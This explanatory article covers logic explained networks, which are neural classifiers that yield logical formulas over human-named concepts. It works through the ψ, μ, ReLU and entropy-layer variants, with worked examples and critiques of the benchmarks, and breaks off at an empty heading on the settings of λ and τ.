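# Entropy-based logic explained networks and the rules read from them

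## Concept classifiers and the logical formulas that can describe them

A logic explained network (LEN) is a neural network that classifies inputs by concepts, which are properties people can name, such as "has a black bill", and produces a logical formula over those concepts for each class. In a bird-recognition task, one LEN produced the formula "forehead colour yellow AND primary colour black" for the yellow-headed blackbird. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes the general family. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) presents the version that produced the blackbird formula. Its first layer, called an entropy layer, has a training penalty that favours using few concepts per class. Both papers are aimed at safety-critical uses such as medicine, where a doctor may want to check the grounds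 for a prediction before acting on it.

### From input to concepts to class

The design builds on the concept bottleneck model, an older idea that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. An encoder g takes the raw input x, such as a photograph, and outputs k scores, one per concept. A label head f maps those scores to a score for each class, so the full prediction is f(g(x)). Since f never receives x, any information about the class has to pass through the concept scores. In one of Koh and colleagues' tasks, g scores ten clinical concepts in a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and f uses those scores to predict a grade of arthritis. A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that one score, and f then recomputes the grade.

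Koh and colleagues trained the two parts independently (f learns from the true concept labels), sequentially (f learns from the scores of a finished g) and jointly (one loss for concepts and classes together). On bird photographs the error rates were 24.0%, 24.3% and 19.9% respectively, against 17.5% for a standard network that ignores concepts. Joint training comes closest because it can shift the concept scores towards whatever helps the classification, but this makes it a problem to take the scores at face value. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, added joint training to a model that scores each concept from a small image patch. The species accuracy recoverable from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while the accuracy of the concepts themselves fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. A formula over such scores could describe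 f correctly while naming concepts that no longer match the image.

A LEN takes the place of f. The encoder g, if there is one, remains an ordinary opaque network that the extracted formulas don't explain. Some inputs need no encoder. A hospital record, for example, already consists of named quantities, which only need converting to values between 0 and 1 before they go into f. Ciravegna and colleagues also train LENs to imitate another classifier, and the formulas then approximate that classifier's behaviour.

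### Why a ranking of concepts is not enough

Most explanation methods score the input features by importance. Barbiero and colleagues object that such scores leave out how the network combines the features. Two concepts, c₁ and c₂, are enough to show the problem:

| c₁ | c₂ | c₁ AND c₂ | c₁ OR c₂ | c₁ XOR c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
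| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

XOR, the exclusive or, is true when exactly one of the two concepts is present. Swapping c₁ and c₂ changes none of the three output columns, so if the four rows are equally common, any importance score that treats the two concepts alike must rate them equally under all three functions. It is then true of all three classifiers that both concepts matter equally, even though the classifiers give different outputs. OR and XOR differ only when both concepts are present, while the third function differs from each of them on at least half of the rows.

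The weights of a linear label head carry more than a ranking, since they have signs and add up. But a linear head cannot compute XOR. Suppose it predicts the class whenever w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b is positive. The two middle rows of XOR's truth table require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The first and last rows require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, a contradiction. A head with hidden layers can compute XOR, but nobody can read the rule off its weights. Logical formulas are meant to state that rule in a readable form.

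### Writing a Boolean function as a formula

Logical formulas use truth values, but the network works with scores, so the first step is to apply a threshold. Concept scores and network outputs of at least 0.5 count as true (1), and lower ones count as false (0). This loses some information. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, two samples with concept scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (0, 1), so a formula over the thresholded concepts can't distinguish them, even though the network can treat them differently.

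A literal is a concept or its negation, such as c₁ or ¬c₁ ("not c₁"). A minterm uses AND (written ∧) to join one literal for every concept in the table, so it describes exactly one row. For example, the row (0, 1) has the minterm ¬c₁ ∧ c₂. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) uses OR (written ∨) to join ANDs of literals, and each AND may leave out some concepts.

Any Boolean function has a DNF, and its truth table supplies one mechanically: take every row where the output is 1, write down its minterm, and join the minterms with ∨. Each minterm is true on its own row and false on all others, so the result is true on exactly the rows where the function is. (If the output is never 1, the formula is simply "false".) For XOR the two middle rows give

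(¬c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂).

Ciravegna and colleagues work through the same case starting from a network's inputs. Scores of (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3) become (0, 1) and (1, 0). A network trained on XOR outputs 1 for both, so each gives a minterm, and the two minterms form the formula above.

The recipe always works, but the formula it produces can be very long. A table over k concepts has 2ᵏ rows, and every row with output 1 adds a minterm of k literals. The bird task has 108 concepts, so its full table would have about 3 × 10³² rows, and each minterm would have 108 literals. LENs make the approach practical by restricting each class to a small subset of the concepts and listing only the combinations that occur in the data. Algebra can also shorten the formula. Barbiero and colleagues note that (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) reduces to "nose", and that standard algorithms find such simplifications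 automatically.

Both papers describe their formulas as first-order logic because each formula begins with "for every input". The rest of each formula uses only AND, OR and NOT.

### What the experiments measure

Two of the four quantities that recur in the experiments are network accuracy and formula accuracy. Network accuracy is how well the network classifies unseen samples. Formula accuracy is how well the class formula, used alone, predicts the true labels. Barbiero and colleagues compute it as an F1 score averaged over classes. F1 combines the share of the formula's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true class members that it identifies. With 200 bird species and roughly the same number of samples for each, plain accuracy would greatly overstate a formula's quality, because a formula that is always false would be right about 99.5% of the time for any one species.

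Fidelity is how often the class formula gives the same answer as the network it came from. It can be high while formula accuracy is low, since a perfect copy of a poor network repeats that network's mistakes. Formula length is the number of literals in the class formula once written in DNF. (The papers' own names for the other three quantities are "model accuracy", "explanation accuracy" and "complexity", the last being formula length.)

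### Four test tasks

Barbiero and colleagues tested the entropy-based network on four tasks, which differ a good deal in where the concepts come from.

MIMIC-II is a public database of intensive-care records covering 32,536 patients and 40,426 admissions. The task is to predict whether a patient recovers or dies. Ciravegna and colleagues, who use the same data, set the horizon at 28 days after admission. The researchers dropped free text, time series and incomplete records, and split continuous measurements into categories, so that age became separate yes-or-no features for low, normal and high. This left 90 features, which go directly into the label head. One extracted formula, of length three, predicts recovery when the record shows no liver disease, stroke or malignancy.

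V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) rates 202 countries from 1789 to 2020. It has 483 low-level indicators, such as media bias or bans on parties, and 82 mid-level indices, such as freedom of expression. The task is to tell electoral democracies from other regimes. One network predicts the indices from the indicators, and a second predicts the class from the indices. The formulas describe only the second network. The class labels come from the same database's high-level indices, so a short formula may partly recover how V-Dem's compilers define electoral democracy. That would still be a fair test of rule extraction, but weaker evidence that short rules are enough for messier questions.

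The MNIST task uses 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. An encoder (a ResNet10, a small image-recognition network) predicts ten concepts, "is a zero" to "is a nine", and the label head decides whether the digit is even or odd. The problem is artificial, but its right answer is well known. It also shows how much a formula's length depends on how the rule is written. "Even" can be written as five minterms of ten literals each, one minterm per even digit, for a length of 50, or as ¬one ∧ ¬three ∧ ¬five ∧ ¬seven ∧ ¬nine, for a length of five. The two formulas agree whenever exactly one digit concept is true. If every concept falls below 0.5, the long formula is false and the short one is true.

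CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as the colour, pattern or shape of the beak, wings and tail. A ResNet10 again predicts the concepts, and the label head predicts the species. Preprocessing matters more for the formulas on CUB than on the other three datasets.

### One attribute vector per species

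The original CUB attributes are noisy because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", for example, every crow photograph gets that label. They kept 112 attributes. Barbiero and colleagues used nearly the same procedure. They set an attribute as present for a species when at least 50% of its images show it, then kept the 108 attributes present in at least ten species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the usual justification, that the raw labels are too noisy and the vote improves performance, but cautions that it may harm fairness in some cases.

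After the vote, all photographs of a species share one attribute vector. Saralajew and colleagues report that no two species have the same vector in the 112-attribute version, so the true labels amount to a lookup table with 200 rows. This makes short rules much easier to find. Each species occupies one row, so one conjunction can cover it and the formula needs no OR. The conjunction needs only enough of the 108 literals to exclude the other 199 rows. If each added literal rules out at least half of the remaining species, eight literals suffice. Fewer are needed when the attributes are distinctive. For example, "yellow forehead" and "primarily black" were enough for the yellow-headed blackbird. One positive literal can never be enough, because every attribute that survived the filter occurs in at least ten species.

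This counting argument concerns the labels. The encoder predicts the shared vector from pixels, and its errors can spread a species over several rows again. But its training targets don't vary within a species, and a good encoder will come close to them.

Saralajew and colleagues found that per-image labels agree with the majority-vote labels on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs, and on about 84% when they kept only the annotations marked as most certain. The labels differ because some attributes are out of view in a given photograph, some belong to a minority plumage that the vote removes, and some are annotation errors. The best classifier trained on the per-image labels reached a species accuracy of only 37.5%. They do not treat this as a strict upper limit, because an image model may pick up graded evidence that yes-or-no labels miss. But it suggests that rules over the per-image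 labels, short or long, would identify most birds poorly. Short and accurate CUB formulas are therefore partly a product of the relabelling, and they are weak evidence about tasks like MIMIC-II, where two patients with the same outcome can have quite different records.

The relabelling also affects what a literal means. An encoder trained on majority-vote labels is rewarded for predicting grey legs even when the legs are out of frame, which it can do by recognising the species from other features. Saralajew and colleagues observed this in their patch-based model, where each concept score traces back to one spot in the image. Under majority-vote labels, the scores for head concepts peaked near the right part in 80% of the cases tested, but those for body concepts did so in only 18%, because the model mostly used the head for those too. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. They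 did not test the encoder that Barbiero and colleagues used, but it learned from the same kind of labels, so a literal such as "solid wing pattern" in a CUB formula may well depend on the appearance of the bird's head.

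## Sparsity from weight penalties and pruning

Majority-vote labels make short rules possible on CUB, but training for accuracy alone does not favour them. A label head trained this way usually puts some weight on all 108 concepts, so each minterm read from it needs 108 literals. Three members of the LEN family, the ψ, μ and ReLU networks, give shorter formulas because training penalises their weights and pruning removes connections with small weights.

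All three use an L1 penalty, which adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to the training loss, where λ sets the strength. They use absolute values because this penalty can make weights exactly zero. For example, if the loss for a single weight w is ½(w − a)² without a penalty, the best value is a. Adding λ|w| moves the best value towards zero by λ, or to exactly zero if |a| ≤ λ. A squared penalty of ½λw² gives a/(1 + λ) instead, which is zero only if a is zero. For a = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the L1 penalty gives 0 and the squared penalty gives 0.2. The drawback is that L1 also shrinks the weights that matter. With the same λ, a best value of 2 becomes 1.5.

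In practice, gradient steps rarely set weights to exactly zero, and it is hard to predict how many weights a given λ will leave nonzero. Pruning addresses both problems, but the three networks prune in different places, so their trade-offs differ.

### The ψ network: a formula for every neuron

The ψ network limits each neuron to a few inputs so that every neuron can have its own manageable truth table. In *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation*, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020) used sigmoid units throughout, so that each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1 that they could convert to false or true. Their L1 penalty covers all the layers. The pruning procedure removes the smallest weight going into each neuron, trains the network briefly so that the other weights can adapt, and repeats this until every neuron has exactly q inputs. In *Learning Logic Explanations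 by Neural Networks*, a chapter reviewing the whole family, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2023) suggest a q between 2 and 9. A neuron's truth table has 2^q rows, so between 4 and 512, and the method can skip any row that never occurs in the training data.

A single neuron can't compute XOR, but two hidden units and an output unit can. With weights picked by hand, and with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as the sigmoid, one such network is

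h₁ = σ(10c₁ − 10c₂ − 5)

h₂ = σ(−10c₁ + 10c₂ − 5)

y = σ(10h₁ + 10h₂ − 5).

Its values on the four combinations of concepts are:

| c₁ | c₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After rounding, h₁ is true only in the row (1, 0), so its formula is c₁ ∧ ¬c₂. In the same way, the formula of h₂ is ¬c₁ ∧ c₂. The output unit is true whenever at least one hidden unit is, which gives h₁ ∨ h₂. Substituting the hidden formulas into the output formula produces

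(c₁ ∧ ¬c₂) ∨ (¬c₁ ∧ c₂),

which is XOR. Every intermediate step is readable too, and neither of the other two networks offers that.

Fixing q also limits what the network can express. An output can depend on at most q² concepts with one hidden layer and q³ with two, which is four and eight for q = 2. The short rule for "even" from the MNIST task (not one, three, five, seven or nine) involves five concepts, so a ψ network with q = 2 needs a second hidden layer to represent it.

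The rules in a follow-up paper, *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning* (FOL stands for first-order logic), fit these limits. Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020) trained ψ networks with q = 2 to describe one class of object in terms of the others. They set the class's own score to zero in the input so that ψ could not just copy it. One hidden layer gave a four-concept rule for bicycles: a chain wheel, no cow, and either handlebars or a saddle. Two hidden layers gave a seven-concept rule for boats, which states only that a picture of a boat has no bottle, cat, coach, left side, paw, wheel or wing. This rule is a necessary condition, so it can be correct and still be of little use for recognising a boat. The "no cow" in the bicycle rule probably reflects which objects appear together in the dataset.

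A larger q doesn't always make the rules better. In the constraint paper, Ciravegna and colleagues placed ψ on top of a digit classifier with twelve outputs, for the ten digits, "even" and "odd". They trained ψ without target classes, so that it divided the images among its output units, and each unit's formula described what its images had in common. With two inputs per neuron, the formulas included "nine AND NOT even". With six, one formula required "odd", "not even", and either exactly one of one, five, seven and nine or none of them. An image shows only one digit, so the last condition excludes almost nothing, and the list omits "three". Another formula contained "eight OR NOT eight", which is always true. Pruning to a fixed number of inputs can evidently keep a useless concept while dropping a relevant one, and the researchers noted that the rules became less readable as q grew.

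Merging the neurons' formulas causes a separate problem because each neuron adds its own rounding error. For example, an output unit could have the weights used above for XOR, in a network where both hidden units can reach 0.4 at once. When they do, each rounds to false, so the merged formula is false, but the network outputs σ(4 + 4 − 5) = σ(3), or about 0.95, which rounds to true.

The choice of threshold can also change the rule read from the same weights. In the constraint paper, a neuron counts as true above 0.75, whereas Ciravegna and colleagues round to the nearest integer in the follow-up. The follow-up's example is a small network in which one hidden unit outputs 0.6 when only c₁ is present, 0.8 when only c₂ is, 1.0 for both and 0.0 for neither. The output unit is true exactly when this hidden unit is false. Rounding at 0.5 turns the hidden unit into c₁ ∨ c₂ and the final formula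 into ¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂. At 0.75, the hidden unit becomes c₂ and the final formula ¬c₂. Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 chapter that merging adds up the approximation errors, and recommend reading the formula from the inputs and outputs of the whole network instead. This avoids the rounding inside the network but gives up the separate formula for each neuron.

Neither of the 2020 papers measured how well the rules classify or how closely they match the network. Both printed selected rules and scored the underlying classifier, which was trained together with ψ and often improved when labels were scarce. With one labelled example per class on MNIST, the share of images with all twelve outputs correct rose from 31.7% to 46.5%. With 100 labelled examples per class, it rose from 84.5% to 86.7%. On PASCAL-Part, the image collection behind the bicycle and boat rules, the best F1 gain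 with 10 labels per class was 2.8 points in the constraint paper and 1.5 points in the follow-up. The gain in the follow-up shrank to 0.4 points with 100 labels per class. These results suggest that learned rules can help a classifier use unlabelled images, but they are not evidence that the rules are faithful to the network.

### The μ network: one set of concepts for all classes

A formula's length depends on how many concepts enter the network, not on how dense the later layers are, so keeping it short doesn't require limiting every neuron. In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2021) therefore applied an L1 penalty only to the first layer of the μ network, and pruned whole concepts instead of single connections.

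To decide which concepts to drop, they took the weights that lead from concept j to the hidden units, computed the L2 norm of this list (the square root of the sum of squares), and divided it by the largest such norm among all concepts:

sⱼ = ‖wⱼ‖₂ / maxₖ ‖wₖ‖₂.

They dropped every concept with sⱼ below 0.5. Suppose three concepts feed two hidden units with weights (3, 4), (1, 2) and (0, 3). The norms are 5, about 2.24 and 3. Dividing by the largest norm gives scores of 1, 0.45 and 0.6, so the second concept is dropped. They then read the formula from a truth table over the remaining concepts and the network's final output, without any rounding in between.

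The norm is only a rough measure of a concept's importance. The later layers carry no penalty, so a concept with small first-layer weights may still have a large effect if a later weight amplifies it. Further training after pruning can repair some of the damage, as a worked example in the code repository of Ciravegna and colleagues shows. The task is XOR over two features, with two irrelevant features added. Halfway through 100 epochs (passes over the training data), the program pruned two of the four features. Validation accuracy fell from 93% to 78% one epoch later, recovered to 92% after two more, and ended at 97%. The extracted formula was the intended rule, (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₁). On the test data, the formula was 100% accurate and the network 99%. This is an easy case, because an exact rule exists and involves only two inputs.

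The μ network is poorly suited to tasks with many classes. All classes share the first layer, so dropping a concept there drops it for every class, and the network has to keep every concept that any class needs. On CUB, the yellow-headed blackbird may need only "yellow forehead" and "primarily black", but the other 199 species need other combinations. Together they could easily require most of the 108 attributes, and the minterms for the blackbird would then contain all of those attributes too.

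Training a separate μ network for each class avoids this, because each class then has its own first layer and its own pruned set of concepts. For CUB this means 200 networks. The XOR example seems to work this way even with two classes, since the message "Pruned 2/4 features" appears twice in its training log. Separate networks keep the formulas short, but the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of classes, and the classes can no longer share hidden units. Separate networks are less necessary for a ψ network with several outputs, because each output can keep its own sparse paths back to the concepts.

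### The ReLU network: pruning for one input

Pruning a ψ or μ network changes the network itself and can reduce its accuracy. The ReLU network avoids this because it keeps all its connections, and pruning applies only to a new simplified copy for each input.

The copy exists because of how ReLU units work. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z). For any given input, the unit is either active, and passes z on unchanged, or inactive, and outputs 0. Let c be the vector of concept scores, and take one hidden layer, h = ReLU(W₁c + b₁). Write D(c) for the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Then h = D(c)(W₁c + b₁), and the class scores before the final activation function are

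W₂h + b₂ = W₂D(c)W₁c + W₂D(c)b₁ + b₂.

The right-hand side has the form Ŵ(c)c + b̂(c), where

Ŵ(c) = W₂D(c)W₁ and b̂(c) = W₂D(c)b₁ + b₂.

With a second hidden layer, the same substitution gives

Ŵ(c) = W₃D₂(c)W₂D₁(c)W₁

b̂(c) = W₃D₂(c)(W₂D₁(c)b₁ + b₂) + b₃.

For any one input, the network reduces to a single affine map, however deep it is. The map has one weight per concept and class, plus a constant. The method discards the small weights and joins the remaining concepts into a conjunction. A concept appears as a positive literal if its score is above 0.5 and as a negative literal otherwise.

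The map stays the same only while the same units are active. For XOR, for example, let h₁ = ReLU(c₁ − c₂) and h₂ = ReLU(c₂ − c₁), and let the class score be h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, where a positive score means true. For the input (0.9, 0.1), only h₁ is active, and the map is c₁ − c₂ − 0.5. For (0.1, 0.9), only h₂ is active, and the map is −c₁ + c₂ − 0.5. The weights have opposite signs in the two maps, so the explanation is c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ for the first input and ¬c₁ ∧ c₂ for the second, and neither describes the whole class. A network with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active units, and each pattern can have its own map.

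Even where the map holds, the conjunction can be too broad. Suppose the map is c₁ + 0.4c₂ + 0.4c₃ − 1.2. The input (1, 1, 1) scores 0.6 and belongs to the class. If pruning leaves only c₁, the explanation is "c₁", which is also true of (1, 0, 0), an input that scores −0.2 and that the network places outside the class. The dropped concepts still affect every prediction in the ReLU network, whereas in a ψ or μ network they would have no influence left and further training would have adjusted the remaining weights.

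The conjunction can also be too narrow. With the map c₁ + c₂ − 0.5, either concept alone is enough for the class. The input (1, 0) gets the explanation c₁ ∧ ¬c₂, although the absence of c₂ did not support the prediction. Describing the class then takes several such conjunctions, joined by OR.

Ciravegna and colleagues apply a mild L1 penalty to all layers of the ReLU network to limit the variation between inputs, intending to encourage the same connection patterns for similar samples. They concede that this kind of pruning gives no general insight into the model's behaviour, because it concerns only the input at hand.

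### The 2021 benchmark

In 2021, Ciravegna and colleagues compared the ψ, μ and ReLU networks with other classifiers on tasks that included MIMIC-II, MNIST and CUB. The readable classifiers included decision trees, logistic regression and Bayesian rule lists, which are ordered lists of if–then rules learned by a probabilistic method. The opaque ones were a random forest and an ordinary neural network. The code also includes two methods that explain an existing model. Anchors looks for conditions that are enough to keep a single prediction unchanged, and DeepRED, an older technique, extracts rules neuron by neuron, much as the ψ network does.

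The paper's main claim is that LENs can classify better than decision trees and Bayesian rule lists while producing more compact explanations, but the three networks don't share these advantages equally. In their 2023 chapter, Ciravegna and colleagues rate the ψ network as highly interpretable but low in classification performance. They say the ReLU network, which keeps its full capacity, achieves state-of-the-art classification but gives explanations that hold only locally. The network pruned at the first layer falls between the two. The developers ran the competing methods themselves, so the comparisons depend on how well they implemented and tuned those methods. They note in their documentation that their DeepRED implementation "has still some issues", so outperforming it would be weak evidence for LENs.

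The benchmark included ordinary classification, a test with adversarially altered CUB images, and a task in which a LEN explained a black-box model on MIMIC-II. For that task, the LEN is trained as usual, except that the black box's predictions replace the true labels. The formula therefore describes the LEN, which in turn imitates the black box. If the formula agrees with the LEN on 95% of patients, and the LEN agrees with the black box on 95%, the formula is guaranteed to match the black box on only 90%. A close match also does not show that the LEN and the black box use the same concepts. When two entries in a hospital record nearly always occur together, the LEN may rely on one and the black box on the other.

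The remaining task was clustering on MNIST, where the LEN has to form groups without class labels and then describe each group by a formula. The training objective is to maximise the mutual information between inputs and outputs,

H(f) − H(f | X).

H(f) is the entropy of the cluster assignments over the whole dataset, and is highest when all clusters are equally large. H(f | X) is the average uncertainty about the cluster of a single sample. With two clusters, a confident and even split scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Putting every sample into one cluster scores 0 − 0 = 0, and leaving every sample undecided between the two scores 1 − 1 = 0. The objective therefore rules out both trivial solutions, but it also favours groups of equal size, whether or not the data contain such groups. It suits MNIST, which has roughly as many even digits as odd ones, but would be much less suitable for finding a rare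 disease in a set of patient records.

The three networks are now mostly of historical interest. Barbiero and colleagues kept the ψ network as a baseline for the entropy-based version, and the 2023 chapter still presents the ψ and ReLU networks as ready-made architectures. The chapter replaces the μ network with the entropy network, which also prunes at the first layer but has separate weights there for each class, so one network can keep a different set of concepts for each class.

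## How the entropy layer selects concepts for each class

The entropy layer has separate weights for each class, so one network's formulas for different classes can use different concepts, even if the classes share the later layers. On V-Dem, for example, Barbiero and colleagues' formula for electoral democracies uses three concepts: clean elections, elected officials and civil society participation. Their formula for the opposite class uses those three plus equal access to power and equal distribution of resources.

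### The forward pass for one class

Take one class, and suppose that the first layer has m hidden neurons, so that m weights lead out of each concept. The layer measures the size of concept j by adding up the absolute values of its weights:

γⱼ = |w₁ⱼ| + |w₂ⱼ| + … + |wₘⱼ|.

This is the L1 norm again, but here it measures a concept's weights instead of penalising them. A softmax then converts the sizes into shares that add up to 1:

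αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ).

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how unequal the shares are. A low τ gives nearly everything to the concept with the largest γ, and a high τ makes the shares almost equal. Dividing each share by the largest one gives the relevance score,

rⱼ = αⱼ / maxₗ αₗ,

so the top concept always scores 1. Finally, the layer multiplies each concept by its relevance score and applies an ordinary linear map,

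h = W(r ⊙ c) + b,

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector h then passes through the activation function and the remaining layers.

Barbiero and colleagues divide each share α by the largest share to avoid numerical problems with values close to zero. If 108 concepts had equal shares, each α would be 1/108, and multiplying the input by it would reduce the input almost to zero. The division also makes a threshold of 0.5 usable. The shares add up to 1, so at most two of them can reach 0.5, but any number of the relevance scores produced by the division can.

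Here are the values for four concepts at two temperatures:

| Concept | γ | α (τ = 0.7) | r (τ = 0.7) | α (τ = 5) | r (τ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.61 |

If all four concepts are present, with scores of 1, then at τ = 0.7 the linear map receives (1, 0.56, 0.06, 0.03). The last two values are close to 0, as if those concepts were almost absent. The formula can use only concepts with a relevance score of at least 0.5, which allows the first two at τ = 0.7 and all four at τ = 5. The network still receives the scaled-down values of any excluded concepts, which matters for the formula's fidelity.

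The relevance scores depend on the weights, not the input, so each class has a fixed set of scores after training. The retained concepts can therefore be used in a formula for the whole class, whereas the concepts retained by the ReLU network change from one input to the next.

### Why the gap between weights decides

The denominator of the softmax is the same for every concept, so it cancels when one share is divided by another:

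rⱼ = exp(−(γₘₐₓ − γⱼ)/τ).

This is at least 0.5 exactly when

γₘₐₓ − γⱼ ≤ τ ln 2 ≈ 0.69τ.

The layer therefore keeps a concept if its γ is within τ ln 2 of the largest γ. At τ = 0.7 the permitted gap is 0.49, so in the example the layer keeps only the first concept and the second, whose gap is 0.4. At τ = 5 the permitted gap is 3.47, which is more than the largest γ.

The μ network of Ciravegna and colleagues uses a ratio instead, and keeps a concept whose norm is at least half the largest. Doubling all the weights leaves every ratio unchanged but doubles every gap. In the example, doubling gives γ = (6.0, 5.2, 2.0, 1.0), which puts the second concept 0.8 behind the first. At τ = 0.7, its score in the entropy layer falls to 0.32, and the concept drops out of the formula.

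Barbiero and colleagues correctly note that the network drops a concept as its γ approaches zero, but under the gap rule the formula may still keep that concept. If the largest γ is below τ ln 2, every concept passes the cut, including one whose weights are all exactly zero. With τ = 5 and a largest γ of 3.0, such a concept would score exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. At that temperature, the rule can exclude a concept only after training has raised at least one γ above 3.47.

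### The entropy penalty and its gradient

The training loss has to give the network a reason to open these gaps. The entropy of a class's shares is

H = −Σⱼ αⱼ ln αⱼ.

The entropy of a class's concept shares is zero when one concept has the entire share and reaches its maximum, ln k, when all k concepts have equal shares. The full loss is the usual cross-entropy plus λ times the sum of these entropies over all classes.

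To see how the penalty changes the weights, consider a small increase in γⱼ. It raises concept j's own share and lowers the others:

∂αⱼ/∂γⱼ = αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)/τ, and ∂αₗ/∂γⱼ = −αₗαⱼ/τ for l ≠ j.

The derivative of −αₗ ln αₗ with respect to αₗ is −(ln αₗ + 1). Multiplying the two and adding up over all concepts gives

∂H/∂γⱼ = −(αⱼ/τ)[ln αⱼ + 1 − Σₗ αₗ(ln αₗ + 1)].

The sum inside the brackets equals 1 − H, which leaves

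∂H/∂γⱼ = −(αⱼ/τ)(ln αⱼ + H).

Gradient descent moves each γ opposite to its gradient, so the penalty raises γⱼ when αⱼ is greater than e^(−H) and lowers it when αⱼ is smaller. For the four concepts at τ = 0.7, H is 0.86 and e^(−H) is 0.42. Only the first concept has an α above 0.42. The four gradients are −0.31, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08, so the penalty raises the first γ and lowers the other three.

These gradients sum to zero, as they do for any set of shares. The concepts therefore compete, in that the penalty shifts weight from some to others without directly reducing the total.

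The second concept is among those that lose weight, even though its score of 0.56 is above the cut. The penalty is lowest when a single concept has the entire share. A rule such as XOR needs two concepts, and only the cross-entropy can keep the second one. The penalty is λ ln 2, or 0.69λ, higher for two equally weighted concepts than for one, so a second concept has to lower the cross-entropy by at least that much to be worth keeping.

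The factor αⱼ also weakens the penalty on a concept with a tiny share. The penalty widens the gap until the relevance score is small, then largely stops acting on that concept, without setting its weights to zero.

An L1 penalty on the same weights, by contrast, lowers every γ at the same rate until some weights reach zero. Until then, the gaps between the γ values stay the same, and so do the relevance scores. For example, (3.0, 2.6, 1.0, 0.5) and (2.5, 2.1, 0.5, 0) have identical scores. Subtracting another 0.5 wherever possible gives (2.0, 1.6, 0, 0), and the fourth concept's score at τ = 0.7 rises from 0.03 to 0.06 because the largest γ is now closer to the fourth. In practice, the cross-entropy loss counteracts the shrinking of useful concepts' weights, so L1 can still widen the gaps indirectly. But it can never enlarge the leading weights.

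### The toy comparison of L1 and entropy

Barbiero and colleagues compared the two penalties on a dataset of eight samples, with four features and two target classes, y and z, plus the complements of both:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
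| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The class y is x₁ XOR x₂. The paper describes z in words as the OR of x₃ and x₄, but its formula uses the symbol for AND. In the table that Barbiero and colleagues used for training, z = 1 whenever at least one of the two features is present, so the target was OR.

Three networks, each with hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU units, were trained for 18,000 epochs. Model A had an ordinary first layer and an L1 penalty, model B an entropy layer and an L1 penalty, and model C an entropy layer and the entropy penalty. The penalty weight λ was 10⁻⁴ in all three. In model A, L1 removed some connections, but the first-layer weights did not make clear which features mattered for which class. Model B gave separate scores for each class, but x₃ scored about 0.99 for y, even though x₁ and x₂ determine y completely. Model C gave low scores to the features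 each class did not need, and its formulas matched the true rules.

From this, Barbiero and colleagues conclude that L1 does not sufficiently penalise features that are uncorrelated with the class. But x₃ is correlated with y in these data. Whenever x₃ is 1, y is 0, and their correlation is −1/3, as strong as the +1/3 correlation between x₁ and y. Although x₃ is redundant once x₁ and x₂ are known, a network could reasonably treat it as evidence against y. If model B did so, its score of 0.99 described that network fairly. The experiment still supports the entropy penalty for short formulas, since it removed a redundant concept that L1 left in, but it is weak evidence that L1 gives misleading scores.

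The comparison is also uneven because the same λ doesn't give the two penalties the same strength. L1 adds up the absolute values of many weights, while the entropy of four shares can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39, per class. Barbiero and colleagues do not report other values of λ, so a stronger or weaker L1 penalty might have removed x₃. They also didn't train a fourth model with an entropy layer and no penalty, so model C's success could come partly from the layer itself.

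### The settings of λ and τ

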